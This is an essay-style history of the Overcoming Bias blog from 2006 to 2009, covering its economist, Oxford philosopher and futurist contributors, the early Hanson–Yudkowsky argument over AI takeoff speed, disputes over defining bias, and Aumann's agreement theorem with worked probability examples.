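# Overcoming Bias, 2006–2009: the blog where economists, Oxford philosophers and amateur futurists argued about AI, and its influence on the takeoff debate

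## The people and institutions before November 2006

Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog. According to its *About* page, its theme was how to move beliefs closer to reality despite overconfidence, wishful thinking and mistakenly assuming one has already corrected for them. Most of the early posts were by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist of artificial intelligence who worked at a small California nonprofit. The blog matters to the history of AI because Hanson and Yudkowsky used it in late 2008 to argue over how quickly machines might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

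The blog's writers came mostly from economics, philosophy at Oxford, and the mailing lists where amateur futurists had been arguing since the early 1990s. Several, most obviously Hanson, belonged to more than one of these groups.

### Who they were

Hanson came to economics late. He took master's degrees in physics and philosophy at the University of Chicago in 1984 and then went to work on AI. His official George Mason University biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, lists nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed, the aerospace company, and NASA. In his spare time he designed institutions. He still considers the prediction market his best design. In such a market, people trade contracts that pay, say, a dollar if a stated event happens. If the contract trades at 30 cents, the traders are collectively putting the chance at about 30 percent, and anyone with better information can make money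 by trading, which moves the price toward a more accurate estimate. Hanson has worked on these markets since 1988. He helped set up one inside Xanadu, a hypertext company, in 1990, and later one for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

The DARPA market caused an uproar in the press in 2003. In an autobiographical note preserved on Midas Oracle as *Robin Hanson*, Hanson says he thinks the controversy helped him get tenure in 2005, because his colleagues liked seeing senators denounce him. Tenure left him free to blog. Those colleagues included the economists Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen. On his old homepage, Hanson describes long conversations with both but regrets that they lacked "a can-do engineering spirit and gee-whiz techie gossip."

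Hanson could get the gossip from the Extropians, an email list for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to go beyond the limits of the human body and mind. He had taken part since 1991 but refused to call himself an extropian, or any other kind of "-ian." He said he especially enjoyed the posts of Hal Finney, a programmer.

Yudkowsky's background was entirely in this world. In November 1996 he wrote the first version of an online essay, "Staring into the Singularity." Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the first message on SL4, his mailing list on superintelligent AI and the risks of human extinction, to February 2000, and the start of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to that July. Brian and Sabine Atkins funded the Institute. Its original purpose was to make advanced AI arrive sooner, though it now campaigns to halt the technology under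 the name Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

The Oxford philosophers gathered around Nick Bostrom. He too had been active among the transhumanists, and in 1998 he and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association. In November 2005 he set up the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, a research center that studied large questions about humanity's prospects, including extinction, until the university closed it in 2024. FHI also studied cognitive bias, on the view that people who reason badly will handle such questions badly. Anders Sandberg, another veteran of the transhumanist discussions, joined its research staff, and Hanson became a research associate at about the time the blog began.

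The circles already overlapped in 1998, when Hanson invited 34 people to comment on the idea of a technological singularity. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson, 1998) gives all the names. Six of them also appear among the 21 contributors on one of the earliest snapshots of Overcoming Bias: Bostrom, Finney, Hanson, Sandberg, Yudkowsky and Peter McCluskey. The actual overlap may be larger, since anyone could join the list and Hanson invited only some of its members.

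### The ideas they brought with them

The oldest of the AI ideas is the *intelligence explosion*, which the statistician I. J. Good named in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He argued that a machine far better than every human at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human ability would fall far behind. Good wanted this to happen, and his article opens, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His argument leaves the speed open, since each generation could take an afternoon or twenty years, and the gains could shrink as the designs improve.

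Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, had been speaking about a coming "singularity" since the 1980s, and in March 1993 he presented the idea at a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. In the essay from that talk, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and said the creation of minds greater than ours would cause it. In the abstract, he predicted that the technical means to create such minds would exist within thirty years and that "shortly after, the human era will be ended."

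*Takeoff* is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. A takeoff is hard, or fast, if it lasts hours to months, and soft, or slow, if it lasts years or more. The terms "hard" and "soft" were in use on the Extropians list eight years before the blog existed. *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) includes Vinge's reply to his critics on the list, dated September 16, 1998, in which he divided the possible futures into no recognizable singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff. He called it foolish to bet on the outcome, but still bet on a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", meaning a sudden change arising from many small connected processes. Much of the later dispute conflates how fast a takeoff is with whether it happens in one place, though the scenario Vinge bet on was both very fast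 and spread out.

Bostrom called the opposite extreme, a world in which a single agency makes the decisions at the highest level, a *singleton*. The term was familiar enough by September 1998 for Mitchell Porter, another list member, to joke that he had settled the truth of Bostrom's "singleton thesis" by flipping a coin.

In *recursive self-improvement*, the process that would drive a fast takeoff, an AI improves the abilities it uses to improve itself. In 1998 Yudkowsky usually wrote of "self-enhancement" and of a "seed AI," the program that starts the process. He described the mechanism on September 7 in reply to Max More, a prominent extropian who expected human-level AI but doubted that it would leap ahead from there. In *Human AI to superhuman*, Yudkowsky (1998) used three quantities: power, the computing hardware an AI has; efficiency, how much thought its code gets out of that hardware;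 and intelligence, the result. A more intelligent AI can write more efficient code for itself, which makes it more intelligent again. He gave the example of a clumsy first design that needs a hundred times the computing power of a human brain. If it learns to use hardware as efficiently as a brain does, it can do its old level of thinking on 1 percent of the machine and use the rest for more. Yudkowsky expected such an AI to get stuck for a while, then jump past the human level. He accepted that it might get stuck at the human level itself, but for ten years at most.

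Another route to machine intelligence, *whole brain emulation*, did not require anyone to understand intelligence. It means copying a particular brain into software closely enough that the copy behaves as the person would. In the 1990s people called this "uploading." The roboticist Hans Moravec had imagined the operation in 1988, with a robot surgeon that scans an open brain a few millimeters at a time, as the essay *Pattern Identity* recounts. Hanson was interested in the labor market afterward. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article for the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) supposed that uploads would arrive before human-level AI of the ordinary kind. Copying a worker would then be fast and cheap, so the number of uploads would climb and wages would fall, even as total wealth rose. He was still working on the subject when the blog began, and "em," his abbreviation for an emulation, became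 part of the blog's vocabulary.

*Friendly AI* is Yudkowsky's term for an AI whose final goals are good for humanity. In 2000 he was openly trying to bring about the singularity, and in *The Plan to Singularity* he looked forward to a seed AI that would improve itself "to the level where it can decide what to do next" (Yudkowsky 2000). He later came to think that the decision might go very badly for people. Designing a Friendly AI, which could be trusted with that decision, became the Institute's main early research problem. It also gave him a practical reason to care about takeoff speed, because nobody could correct the AI's goals after a takeoff that lasted only hours.

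### Two weeks in September 1998

Hanson and Yudkowsky had a version of their 2008 argument ten years earlier, in the open discussion on the Extropians list that followed Hanson's invitations. Hanson argued from the record of human progress that people try the easy, large improvements first, so later ones are harder to find. He added that large improvements are rare anyway, that most growth comes from accumulating small ones, and that the whole world economy improves together. In a post that Yudkowsky (1998) quoted at length in *Re: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson asked why an isolated seed AI should find a long run of easy improvements when nothing like it ever had.

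Yudkowsky thought the comparison was worthless because evolution had improved humans, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. When asked what he relied on instead of analogy, he said he had designed the AI and was describing how he thought it would work.

They also disagreed about what progress in AI is made of. Yudkowsky saw a few big wins in "a vast wasteland of useless failures." Hanson (1998) replied in *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* that if this were so, the half-dozen insights would fit on one short page, and anyone who read it would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He was drawing on his years at Lockheed and NASA. Yudkowsky wrote the page the same day, giving each of five famous systems one sentence. He added that general relativity also fits into two sentences, though understanding them takes years. That last remark supports much of Hanson's point, because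 people learn the small insights during those years.

Yudkowsky did better on history. Hanson had observed that past breakthroughs changed growth rates but never produced a sudden jump in levels. The number of Cro-Magnons, for example, did not multiply a hundredfold in a few years. Yudkowsky replied that evolution had made people smarter, and smarter people had built culture, but being smart had not made anyone's brain better at improving brains. That feedback loop had never been closed, so history offered no example of its effects.

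He expressed the difference as an equation, y′ = P(y), where y is the AI's ability and y′ is the rate at which it grows. In every earlier case, something outside, such as evolution, had set the rate. He also said he would bet everything he owned that a real AI would not follow the equation, and the equation alone does not determine whether ability doubles faster and faster. If P rises in proportion to y, ability doubles at a steady pace. If P rises more slowly, each doubling takes longer than the last. The doublings speed up only if P rises more than proportionally. Yudkowsky's 1996 essay had illustrated this last case with computers that design computers, in which the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and the infinite series ends after four years.

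Hanson criticized that illustration on September 18. He pointed out that the human population had tripled since 1930, yet the doubling time of computer hardware had not shortened to match, and that no one would expect twice as many hardware researchers to halve it. Yudkowsky conceded that the illustration was an introduction to positive feedback, not a forecast. His actual forecast was that, given computing power equal to a human brain and a Manhattan Project to assist him, he thought he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years, and the singularity would come between an hour and a year later.

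By the end of the month they had reduced the question to a toy model. Suppose an AI has a list of ideas for improving itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As it improves, it gets through ideas faster, but it has already used up the most promising ones. *Re: AI big wins* (Yudkowsky, 1998) quotes Hanson's point that these two effects work against each other. Yudkowsky thought they were unlikely to balance, so a given design would either reach its full potential within hours or bog down for centuries. The answer depended on how fast the good ideas run out, and neither had any measurements of that.

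Hanson was nonetheless open to the idea of rapid change. He complained that believers in the singularity had not made clear what it was or given a coherent argument for it, but he also relayed Finney's reminder that Hanson's own curve-fitting pointed to one within the next century. The world economy's doubling time had dropped in a few abrupt steps over history, and another step might be due.

### What a blog could add

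Hanson had set up the 1998 discussion to keep people on one subject, and he thought it failed. He wanted to examine Vinge's concept, but Yudkowsky wanted to discuss what would really happen to the Earth and told him that a concept in Vinge's head was beside the point. Hanson gave up, writing "O.K. Uncle," when Vinge explained that he had no particular scenario in mind.

Two days later Yudkowsky posted a parody in the style of the King James Bible. In it the economist sees the singularity as one more revolution at a knowable pace, the nanotechnologist sees it as control over matter, and Yudkowsky himself sees it as the triumph of intelligence, because he loves intelligence. The parody fairly describes a bias, since everyone has an amateur's grasp of the other fields and trusts his own.

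Hanson and Yudkowsky both looked for something better than a mailing list. On his homepage, Hanson proposed that two people who disagree should each keep a page on the question and revise it until neither could improve his answer to the other. Yudkowsky grew exasperated in the early 2000s with how people reasoned on SL4. He tried and failed to teach them Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. According to LessWrong, the community site that later grew out of his blog posts, he withdrew for a while to work on AI directly, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the underlying reasoning skills first.

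A public blog about bias suited both of them. The list archives were already open to anyone, but few economists or philosophers would read through an extropian mailing list to find the good parts. Many more might read about overconfidence or why informed people disagree, and they could contribute without holding any view on uploads or seed AI. Of the 21 names on that early snapshot, 15 had not been on Hanson's guest list in 1998. One of the 15 was Justin Wolfers, an economist who studied prediction markets.

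## How the blog worked and who wrote for it, 2006–2008

Hanson opened the blog on November 20, 2006, with a post called "How To Join." He presented the blog as a forum from the Future of Humanity Institute for people who wanted to spend "a bit less effort on each specific topic" and a bit more on being less biased in general. Anyone could comment on most posts if their comments were polite, on topic and not very long. To write posts, people had to email Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on the blog's subject, and the organizers moderated the posts. Authors kept the copyright of their work.

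Hanson preferred the word "forum" to "blog." In a forum, he explained, the scholars mostly talk to each other and don't mind if others listen or comment, whereas on a blog they write for other people. His explanation appears in *Overcoming Bias dot com*, a launch notice on the prediction-market site Midas Oracle. The notice also mocked "these 14 luminaries (or so they think they are)" and called the blog's feed format "complete crap."

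*Contributors: Be Half Accessible* describes the plan for the blog as "a cross between a group blog and a conversation among experts" and asks contributors to write half their posts for a wide audience, because otherwise most readers would leave. A group that spent its time discussing Bayesian theory and rarely faced a specific bias or a hard case also might not be very serious about overcoming bias.

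### Who could get an answer from a professor

The essay rule was fairly generous to people without a university post. It required no degree, the essay could have appeared anywhere, and at least one professor was offering to read it. But Hanson decided what counted as thoughtful, and people he already knew had an advantage. One early commenter thought an essay was an odd test for a site made up of short posts and asked whether three sample posts would do.

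Commenting was much quicker. Under a December 2006 post on forecasting, a reader called Chris A, who seems to have worked on oil and gas projects, told Hanson, a professor, that putting probabilities on future events was unscientific. Hanson replied that he cared more about whether predictions were accurate. Chris A then asked how anyone could tell an accurate forecast from a lucky guess. He said oil companies could predict when a platform would start producing because experience had given them good models of the work, but he doubted that anyone had a model like that for the future in general. Hanson told him to check the forecaster's calibration, for example by seeing whether 90 percent of the predictions made with 90 percent confidence came true.

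Readers also commented under the launch post. One urged people to embrace bias because "it will embrace us back," and another recommended his own book on the tribal programming of human behavior.

Overcoming Bias later required comments to be under 500 words and asked that a commenter's name appear no more than twice among the ten most recent comments. Three times was acceptable on rare occasions, but four never was. The length limit probably improved an outsider's chances of getting a reply, because a busy academic can read and answer a short question in a minute. The frequency limit was harder on a reader with a good objection, who had to wait for other people to comment before replying again, while authors were exempt and could reply as often as they liked. Longer comments could go in a monthly open thread, where the post's author might never see them.

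The copyright rule mattered mainly to the authors, because it let an academic try out a half-formed idea and still use it in a paper, and it let Yudkowsky draft a book in public. He wrote 40,965 words of posts in November 2007 alone, not counting comments, and thought that even if he kept only a third, he would nearly match the pace of a professional author.

### Who actually wrote

The launch notice listed 14 authors, including five involved in prediction markets. The early snapshot in Timelines Wiki lists 21 people without their professions, and some fit more than one. Seven can reasonably count as philosophers. Bostrom, Guy Kahane, Rebecca Roache and Nicholas Shackel had Oxford ties, while Erik Angner, Michael Huemer and Eric Schliesser worked elsewhere. Hanson, Wolfers, Eric Zitzewitz and David Balan were economists. Most of the other ten worked with computers, among them Yudkowsky, Finney,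 McCluskey and David Pennock, a computer scientist who studied prediction markets. Sandberg had trained in neuroscience and Paul Gowder in law.

The blog's roster was nearly balanced among economists, Oxford philosophers and amateur futurists, but some contributors posted far more than others. LessWrong's *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts from November 20 to December 14, 2006. Hanson wrote 24, or half. Finney wrote nine, Yudkowsky five and McCluskey three. Bostrom and Kahane wrote two each, and Gowder, Shackel and Adrian Tschoegl one each. The Oxford philosophers together wrote as many posts as Yudkowsky did, and Wolfers, Zitzewitz and Balan wrote none.

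The blog was also less new than its list of contributors suggested. Hanson, Finney, Yudkowsky, McCluskey and Bostrom, who had all taken part in the 1998 singularity discussion, wrote 43 of the 48 posts. Three days after the launch, an outside blogger announced the blog under the headline *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006) and named the same five people.

A year later the mix was somewhat broader. By December 2007 eight people had written ten or more posts: Stuart Armstrong, Balan, Bostrom, Finney, Andrew Gelman, Hanson, James Miller and Yudkowsky. Gelman was a prominent statistician at Columbia University with no stake in uploads or seed AI. Miller, like Balan and Hanson, was an economist, and Armstrong was a mathematician who later worked at FHI. Bostrom was the only one of the seven philosophers to reach ten posts. Output within this group was still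 very uneven, because Yudkowsky was writing more than a thousand words a day.

Some people were contributors in name only. The blog had just cut its list of contributors to people with at least three posts when a reader asked whether one contributor, Mark Miller, had ever posted anything. A search had found his name on the site only in that list.

Overcoming Bias started as Hanson's forum, with a good deal of help from Finney, and became Hanson and Yudkowsky's. The philosophers and the other economists were mostly visitors, but a visitor could still change what the blog discussed for days, as Bostrom soon did.

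### What Oxford contributed

The blog carried FHI's name and involved some of its people, chiefly Bostrom and Hanson. But the launch post included a disclaimer that neither FHI nor Oxford endorsed the authors' opinions, and applications went to Hanson's address in Virginia. The later *About* page lists several organizations as "supporting" the blog, with a note that none had paid anyone to blog.

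Readers could easily overestimate the blog's ties to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). In *Overcoming Bias* (2007), a post on the blog POSIWID, the writer recommended the site as one hosted by FHI, though its official agenda puzzled him. In October 2008 the blogger nameandnature still called it the institute's blog. The institute's name may have attracted readers who would have ignored a site run by an economist and a self-taught AI theorist, but it didn't mean that anyone at Oxford had checked the posts.

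### What counted as bias

Within a week of the launch, the contributors were disagreeing about what bias is. Hanson had remarked in passing that it is "just avoidable systematic error." Bostrom replied on November 25 in *What exactly is bias?* that "avoidable" was the wrong test. He imagined a woman who has never heard of overconfidence and rates herself above average at nearly everything. She could avoid the error by learning about overconfidence, but by that standard Socrates was biased because he hadn't learned about evolution. If she learns all about overconfidence and still can't shake her high opinion of herself, her error is unavoidable, yet Bostrom thought it was plainly a bias.

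He suggested that a bias is a "non-rational factor" that consistently pushes a person's beliefs about a subject in the same direction. By this definition, someone can be biased and still be right, for example if vanity makes her think she is talented and she happens to be. She can also be systematically wrong without being biased, if she reasons well from a plausible assumption that turns out to be false.

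Hanson answered the next day with *To the barricades! Against … what exactly?* He argued that human minds form beliefs partly to make other people like and respect us, which makes those beliefs less accurate. A person who cares unusually much about truth can therefore easily get more of it by giving up some of the social benefits. For example, she can correct for overconfidence by being more modest and accepting that others will think less of her. Hanson proposed that "bias" should usually mean "cheaply avoidable error" and, when precision mattered, error that people can avoid by sacrificing the other things beliefs do for them. When a commenter asked why errors that take more sacrifice to avoid should be acceptable, he said that fixing them has an opportunity cost. He admitted that "Overcoming Error" would have been a cleaner name, though it wouldn't have conveyed why he thought the project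 could work.

Yudkowsky attributed bias to the way the mind is built. *What's a Bias?*, apparently a later revision of his post from November 26, separates biases from errors that occur because information is hard to get or computing power is limited. Plato's ignorance of general relativity was not a bias, but he was biased if being a philosopher led him to think philosophers would make the best kings, through an instinct for self-promotion that all humans share. Yudkowsky also excludes errors that people absorb from their culture.

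These definitions classify ordinary cases differently. A prejudice that a man picked up from his neighbors is a mistake by Yudkowsky's definition, but it can be a bias by Bostrom's and Hanson's. The woman's unshakable self-regard is a bias by Bostrom's definition and probably by Yudkowsky's, but hardly by Hanson's, because she has no easy way to remove it.

Hanson soon gave up on defining bias precisely. In a comment to Yudkowsky, he called the subject "damn hard" to define and said he would concentrate on concrete examples. Bostrom returned to the question later with *Towards a typology of bias*. Setting the definition aside was probably sensible for people who wanted to get on with the work, but it confused newcomers. In August 2007, in the comments at Econlib (2007), home of the economics blog EconLog, a reader named Richard Hammer asked whether Hanson ever defined bias, saying he had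 once looked for a definition on the site and not found one. Hanson responded with a comment on how large biases are, and Hammer thanked him but pointed out that he had asked something else.

Hammer had learned about vacuum tubes as a teenager. In a tube, bias is the steady voltage to which the signal is added, and the tube does not work without it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, made a similar argument in *In What Sense Is "Overcoming Bias" a Good Goal?* (2008), a response to the blog's name more than its contents. He argued that a brain has very little computing power for the problems it faces, so it needs built-in leanings toward the kinds of solution that tend to work in its environment. According to Goertzel, the mathematical arguments for probability theory, which apply to a mind with enormous resources, do not establish which shortcuts a small one should take.

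This is a problem for Yudkowsky's definition, which depends on distinguishing the shape of the machinery from its limited power. One commenter asked whether any such distinction exists. Goertzel accepted replacing instinct with calculation when a judgment depends on a few clear facts, as professional gamblers learned to do long ago. But when someone's knowledge comes from a lot of tangled experience, he thought more varied experience might help more than formal rules. Forecasting AI seems to depend more on this second kind of knowledge.

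Caplan defended the word "bias" in an August 2007 post at Econlib, comparing the advice to "fight error" to telling investors to buy low and sell high. Advice to fight bias is more like telling them when prices tend to be low, because a bias is an identifiable tendency to make certain errors.

### Hanson's complaint about futurists

Hanson applied this way of thinking to forecasting in December 2006, just after *New Scientist* published predictions by leading scientists, including Bostrom. In *Alas Amateur Futurism*, Hanson (2006) complained that the public hears about the future from famous scientists, public intellectuals, gadget salesmen and advocates, but seldom from analysts who spend much of their time working out what it could be like. He rejected the excuse that nobody can be disciplined about the future because the data arrive too late. He suspected that most people don't care much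 about the future itself and use it as an occasion to admire impressive people or take political sides.

Hanson (1999), in *Futurism not so hard afterall?*, had already complained to the Extropians that most people writing about the next millennium were not decent futurists. In a letter to the *Wilson Quarterly*, Hanson (2006) added an economist's explanation. He argued that specialists are careful because they expect someone to check their predictions, and that those in the magazine had been so careful that they made none. The other authors expected no such check and made dramatic predictions. Hanson hoped for more surveys of expert accuracy like the one the psychologist Philip Tetlock had published in 2005. Finney was already blogging about Tetlock's finding that forecasters with a flexible, tentative style do better than those with one big idea.

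The comments on the post were less hopeful. Yudkowsky told Hanson that futurism is a branch of the entertainment industry and that he should deal with it. Finney thought prediction might be close to impossible, because success would pay so well and yet is so rare. Hanson replied that he had belonged to a group that predicted the World Wide Web well before the public knew of it, and that its members had probably ended up worse off for it on average. His reply answers Finney's point about rewards well, but it is weak evidence of skill because he mentioned one success and didn't say how many predictions had failed.

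Hanson counted some of his own work as the missing analysis. Yudkowsky fits Hanson's description of an advocate rather well, since he worked for a nonprofit with a cause and believed that human survival was at stake. Hanson also knew that such classifications are convenient. In a passage quoted at Econlib (2007) that January, he warned that each side in a controversy offers theories of why the other side is biased, and that people don't criticize these theories enough. The EconLog writer who quoted it said he could not "say enough good things" about the blog.

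### What the critics said

Tyler Cowen, Hanson's friend and colleague, doubted that bias deserved so much attention. He jokingly suggested renaming the blog "Reaping the Fruits of Bias" and said that overcoming laziness, or even "inadequate love of Sichuan chili peppers," was often more important. He argued that bias motivates people, and said that a less biased Caplan would write with less energy. Hanson asked for evidence that less biased people are under-motivated, and Cowen did not supply any in that thread.

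Hanson justified the project by arguing that people who join a cause should first make sure they aren't wrong about it. A reader at EconLog objected that reasonable people might leave their causes to work on their biases while unreasonable people carried on, which could make the world worse.

Perry Metzger, another EconLog commenter, thought the ideas didn't withstand scrutiny. He described the blog as "replacing your biases with biases I (Robin) prefer." He gave an example from physics, where new measurements of fundamental constants often fall outside the error bars of earlier ones. He complained that Hanson accused the physicists of fooling themselves but could not say what they should do differently. Hanson replied that anyone whose error bars are consistently too narrow should widen them. This is sound advice, and physicists can follow it without knowing why their error bars are too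 narrow, but they still won't know whether a given measurement is too high or too low.

Others objected to the people on the blog. Matthew C, a former commenter, called it an echo chamber where some leading participants lacked humility and were proud of it. He said one reader's remarks about Yudkowsky's AI project reminded him of his own brief involvement with religion as a teenager. Another reader replied that Matthew was really upset because people there had dismissed his case for psychic powers. The economist Barkley Rosser applauded Hanson's efforts but found Yudkowsky "especially arrogant and biased," though also provocative and clearly very smart.

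Many later writers have compared the rationalist community to a cult, and some former members agree. The comparison is mostly about groups in the San Francisco Bay Area long after 2008, including a violent splinter group that became widely known in 2025. One disgruntled commenter isn't enough to show that the blog was already cult-like.

Razib Khan, who wrote the science blog *Gene Expression*, suspected in August 2008 that many of its readers had a poor intuitive grasp of ordinary people, including religious ones, and therefore built models of human nature that were too simple. Hanson replied that he found the complaint frustrating, because everyone knows the models are too simple and Khan hadn't said what to add (Overcoming Bias, *Monthly Archives*, 2008). He also mentioned that he had been a teenage cultist and that his father and brother had both been church pastors. He argued that people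 who understand others effortlessly don't notice what needs explaining, so a social scientist may be better off slightly baffled. Being baffled may help a social scientist find puzzles, but it is less clear that it helps solve them.

In *Five problems with doing research in the open*, the physicist Nielsen used the blog as an example of the problems that arise when original work reaches a large audience. He considered Hanson one of the most original thinkers he knew. Hanson's posts attracted some great comments, but also "a lot of noise" from people whose cherished beliefs he had challenged. Nielsen thought better tools and filters could fix this.

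The blog did not use peer review to filter what it published. "Academics in Clown Suits," a post from the autumn of 2008, gave one reason to do without it. The post suggested that academics reject some topics unthinkingly because they seem silly, just as they would ignore someone who lectured in a clown suit, however good his work was. Superintelligent AI was certainly one of those topics in 2008, but people can use the same argument to defend topics that really are silly.

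Yudkowsky went further and dismissed much of the expertise that reviewers would have brought. The blog carried the name of an institute run by a philosopher, but that August he wrote there that modern philosophy had gone so far astray that he couldn't use it, even where philosophers seemed to be asking his own questions. Nameandnature, who admired his writing, noted that because Yudkowsky was self-taught, he needed his clever commenters to tell him when he was covering old ground, had missed the standard arguments against his position, or was using terms in his own way. The commenters were in effect his referees, but they reviewed his posts after publication and only when they felt like it. They also had to work fast, because Yudkowsky posted for more than a year without a vacation before taking a break at the end of August, which he limited to a week at most.

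## The first long argument, on when informed people may disagree

The economists, philosophers and futurists on Overcoming Bias worked on different subjects, but from the blog's first weeks they all considered the same question. If someone thinks hard about a matter of fact and then learns that another person, just as clever and well informed, has reached the opposite conclusion, how far should she change her mind? Hanson thought the two should keep changing their minds until they agreed, whereas most people would say she should change hers only a little. He could point to a four-page mathematical proof to support his view.

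### Aumann's theorem

Robert Aumann, a game theorist who later won a Nobel Prize, proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) that two people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly settle on different ones. He published the result "with some diffidence" because the mathematics is trivial once someone has set up the framework.

The theorem has three assumptions. The two people have a *common prior*, meaning they would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. They are Bayesians, so they revise their estimates only by applying Bayes' theorem to what they learn. Their estimates are *common knowledge*, which means both people know both estimates, both know that they both know them, and so on without end.

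Suppose an urn is equally likely to be 70 percent red or 30 percent red, and the rest of the balls are blue. Ann draws a ball, looks at it and puts it back, and then Bob does the same. Neither sees the other's ball. They want the probability that the urn is the mostly red one. Ann draws red, so her estimate is

(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.7.

Bob draws blue and gets 0.3 by the same calculation. When they tell each other their estimates, Ann infers from Bob's 0.3 that he drew blue. She now knows that one red ball and one blue ball were drawn, which is equally likely from either urn, so she moves to 0.5. Bob reasons the same way and moves to 0.5 too.

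Ann changes her estimate because Bob's number reveals something about his evidence. In this case they meet in the middle, but the theorem does not require people to split the difference. If both had drawn red, both would have reported 0.7, and each would then have inferred two red balls and moved up to about 0.84.

Often a listener learns less than that from a number. In Aumann's own example, two people toss a coin of unknown bias and estimate the chance of heads on the next toss. Someone who has seen one head in one toss should say 2/3, and so should someone who has seen three heads in four. A listener who doesn't know how many tosses the other person saw can't tell these cases apart, and may reasonably give more weight to his own tosses. According to Aumann, the two will still reach the same estimate if they keep announcing their revised ones.

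Common knowledge also requires more than each person knowing the other's estimate. Aumann gave an example with four equally likely states of the world, in which some event happens in states 1 and 4. Ann learns only whether the state is one of the first two or one of the last two, and Bob learns only whether it is state 4. If the true state is 1, Ann puts the probability of the event at 1/2 and Bob puts it at 1/3. Each can work out the other's estimate, yet they differ. The estimates aren't common knowledge because Bob can't rule out state 3, in which Ann would not know his estimate. They can resolve the difference by talking. When Bob says "one third," Ann learns that the state isn't 4. In state 3 her estimate would then drop to zero, so when she says "one half," Bob can rule out state 3 and move to 1/2 himself.

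The general proof starts from all the states of the world that fit what is common knowledge. Ann's estimate is the same in each of them, whatever private evidence she has, so it is also the probability of the event across the whole set. The same is true of Bob's estimate. Since they share a prior, the event has only one probability across that set, and their estimates must be equal.

Aumann knew that people who respect each other disagree all the time. He thought this might count against common priors, but he also suggested that people disagree because they suspect each other of the systematic biases that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had described two years earlier.

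### Whether real disagreements are honest

Hanson and his colleague Tyler Cowen wanted to know what the theorem implied about ordinary arguments. They had a first draft by April 2001, and Hanson discussed it on the Extropians list. Finney told him the paper seemed to argue strongly against the assumption that people seek the truth, and Hanson conceded that it did. In the finished version, Hanson and Cowen thanked Finney, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, among many others, for their comments.

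In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) imagined that John and Mary each glimpse a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary knows that first impressions are often wrong, and she has no good reason to trust hers more just because it is hers. If she has better eyesight, both she and John should give her impression more weight. If they can't agree on who sees better, that is another question of fact, and they can pool what they know about it, such as who wears glasses.

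Cowen and Hanson argued that much weaker assumptions than Aumann's lead to similar results. John and Mary don't have to know each other's exact estimates, as long as it is common knowledge that John's estimate of the car's age is at least as high as Mary's. They don't have to be certain that they heard each other correctly, because a small chance of misunderstanding justifies only a small difference between their estimates. They can even be biased if each has a "rational core," like a sensible chief executive who treats reports from irrational employees as mere data. This last claim is harder to apply to real people, since the part of the mind that corrects for bias may be biased too.

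The theory also makes an easily checked prediction. Suppose John says the car is six years old and Mary then says three. If John is rational, Mary should not be able to predict whether his next estimate will be above or below three, because he will have taken her opinion into account. In practice, she can usually predict that he will say more than three.

Cowen and Hanson attributed this stubbornness to *self-favoring priors*, meaning that people start out believing, without much evidence, that they reason better than others. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague. Yet people complain when others think this way, as when a manager assigns himself the most important sales presentation. By "dishonest," Cowen and Hanson meant that people break the standards of reasoning they apply to others, usually while deceiving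 themselves about it. This unusual sense of the word makes their conclusion sound harsher than it is, since they accepted that most people believe what they say in an argument.

They also tried to estimate how many people meet the standard. If one academic in ten thousand met it, and two million academics each had a thousand long conversations, about ten pairs should have found each other and stopped having such disagreements. Cowen and Hanson knew of no such pairs and concluded that these people must be extremely rare or unable to recognize one another. But ten pairs among two million academics would be easy to miss.

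Cowen and Hanson noted that people who had learned the theory kept disagreeing, and Cowen soon did so himself. According to Econlib, he rejected Hanson's 2007 case for putting bias ahead of other causes, a case that relied on the claim that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think.

### Where a prior comes from

The most important assumption is the common prior. If Ann had started out 90 percent sure that the urn was mostly red and Bob had started at 50 percent, one red ball and one blue ball would leave their estimates unchanged, and they would still disagree after sharing all their evidence.

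The futurists had already argued about this. In March 2005, on an extropian mailing list, Finney asked another member, Russell Wallace, whether he would have reached Yudkowsky's probabilities if he had shared Yudkowsky's experiences. Wallace said no, arguing that beliefs about unproven matters also depend on genes.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, explained why genes are a poor excuse for disagreement. Suppose you inherited a gene for optimism and your sister did not. You know this difference is random and unrelated to how well things will turn out. Hanson thought it might be irrational to stay more optimistic than your sister just because of the gene.

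To put this formally, he introduced a *pre-prior*, the probabilities a person would hold before learning which prior nature had given him or anyone else. Call the person's pre-prior *q*, his actual prior *pᵢ*, and the full list of everybody's priors *p*. Hanson's condition is that for any event *E*,

*q*(*E* | *p*) = *pᵢ*(*E*).

In words, if the person updates his pre-prior on who received which prior, he should get the same probability for *E* that his own prior gives. Once he knows his own prior, he can therefore learn nothing more about *E* from other people's priors.

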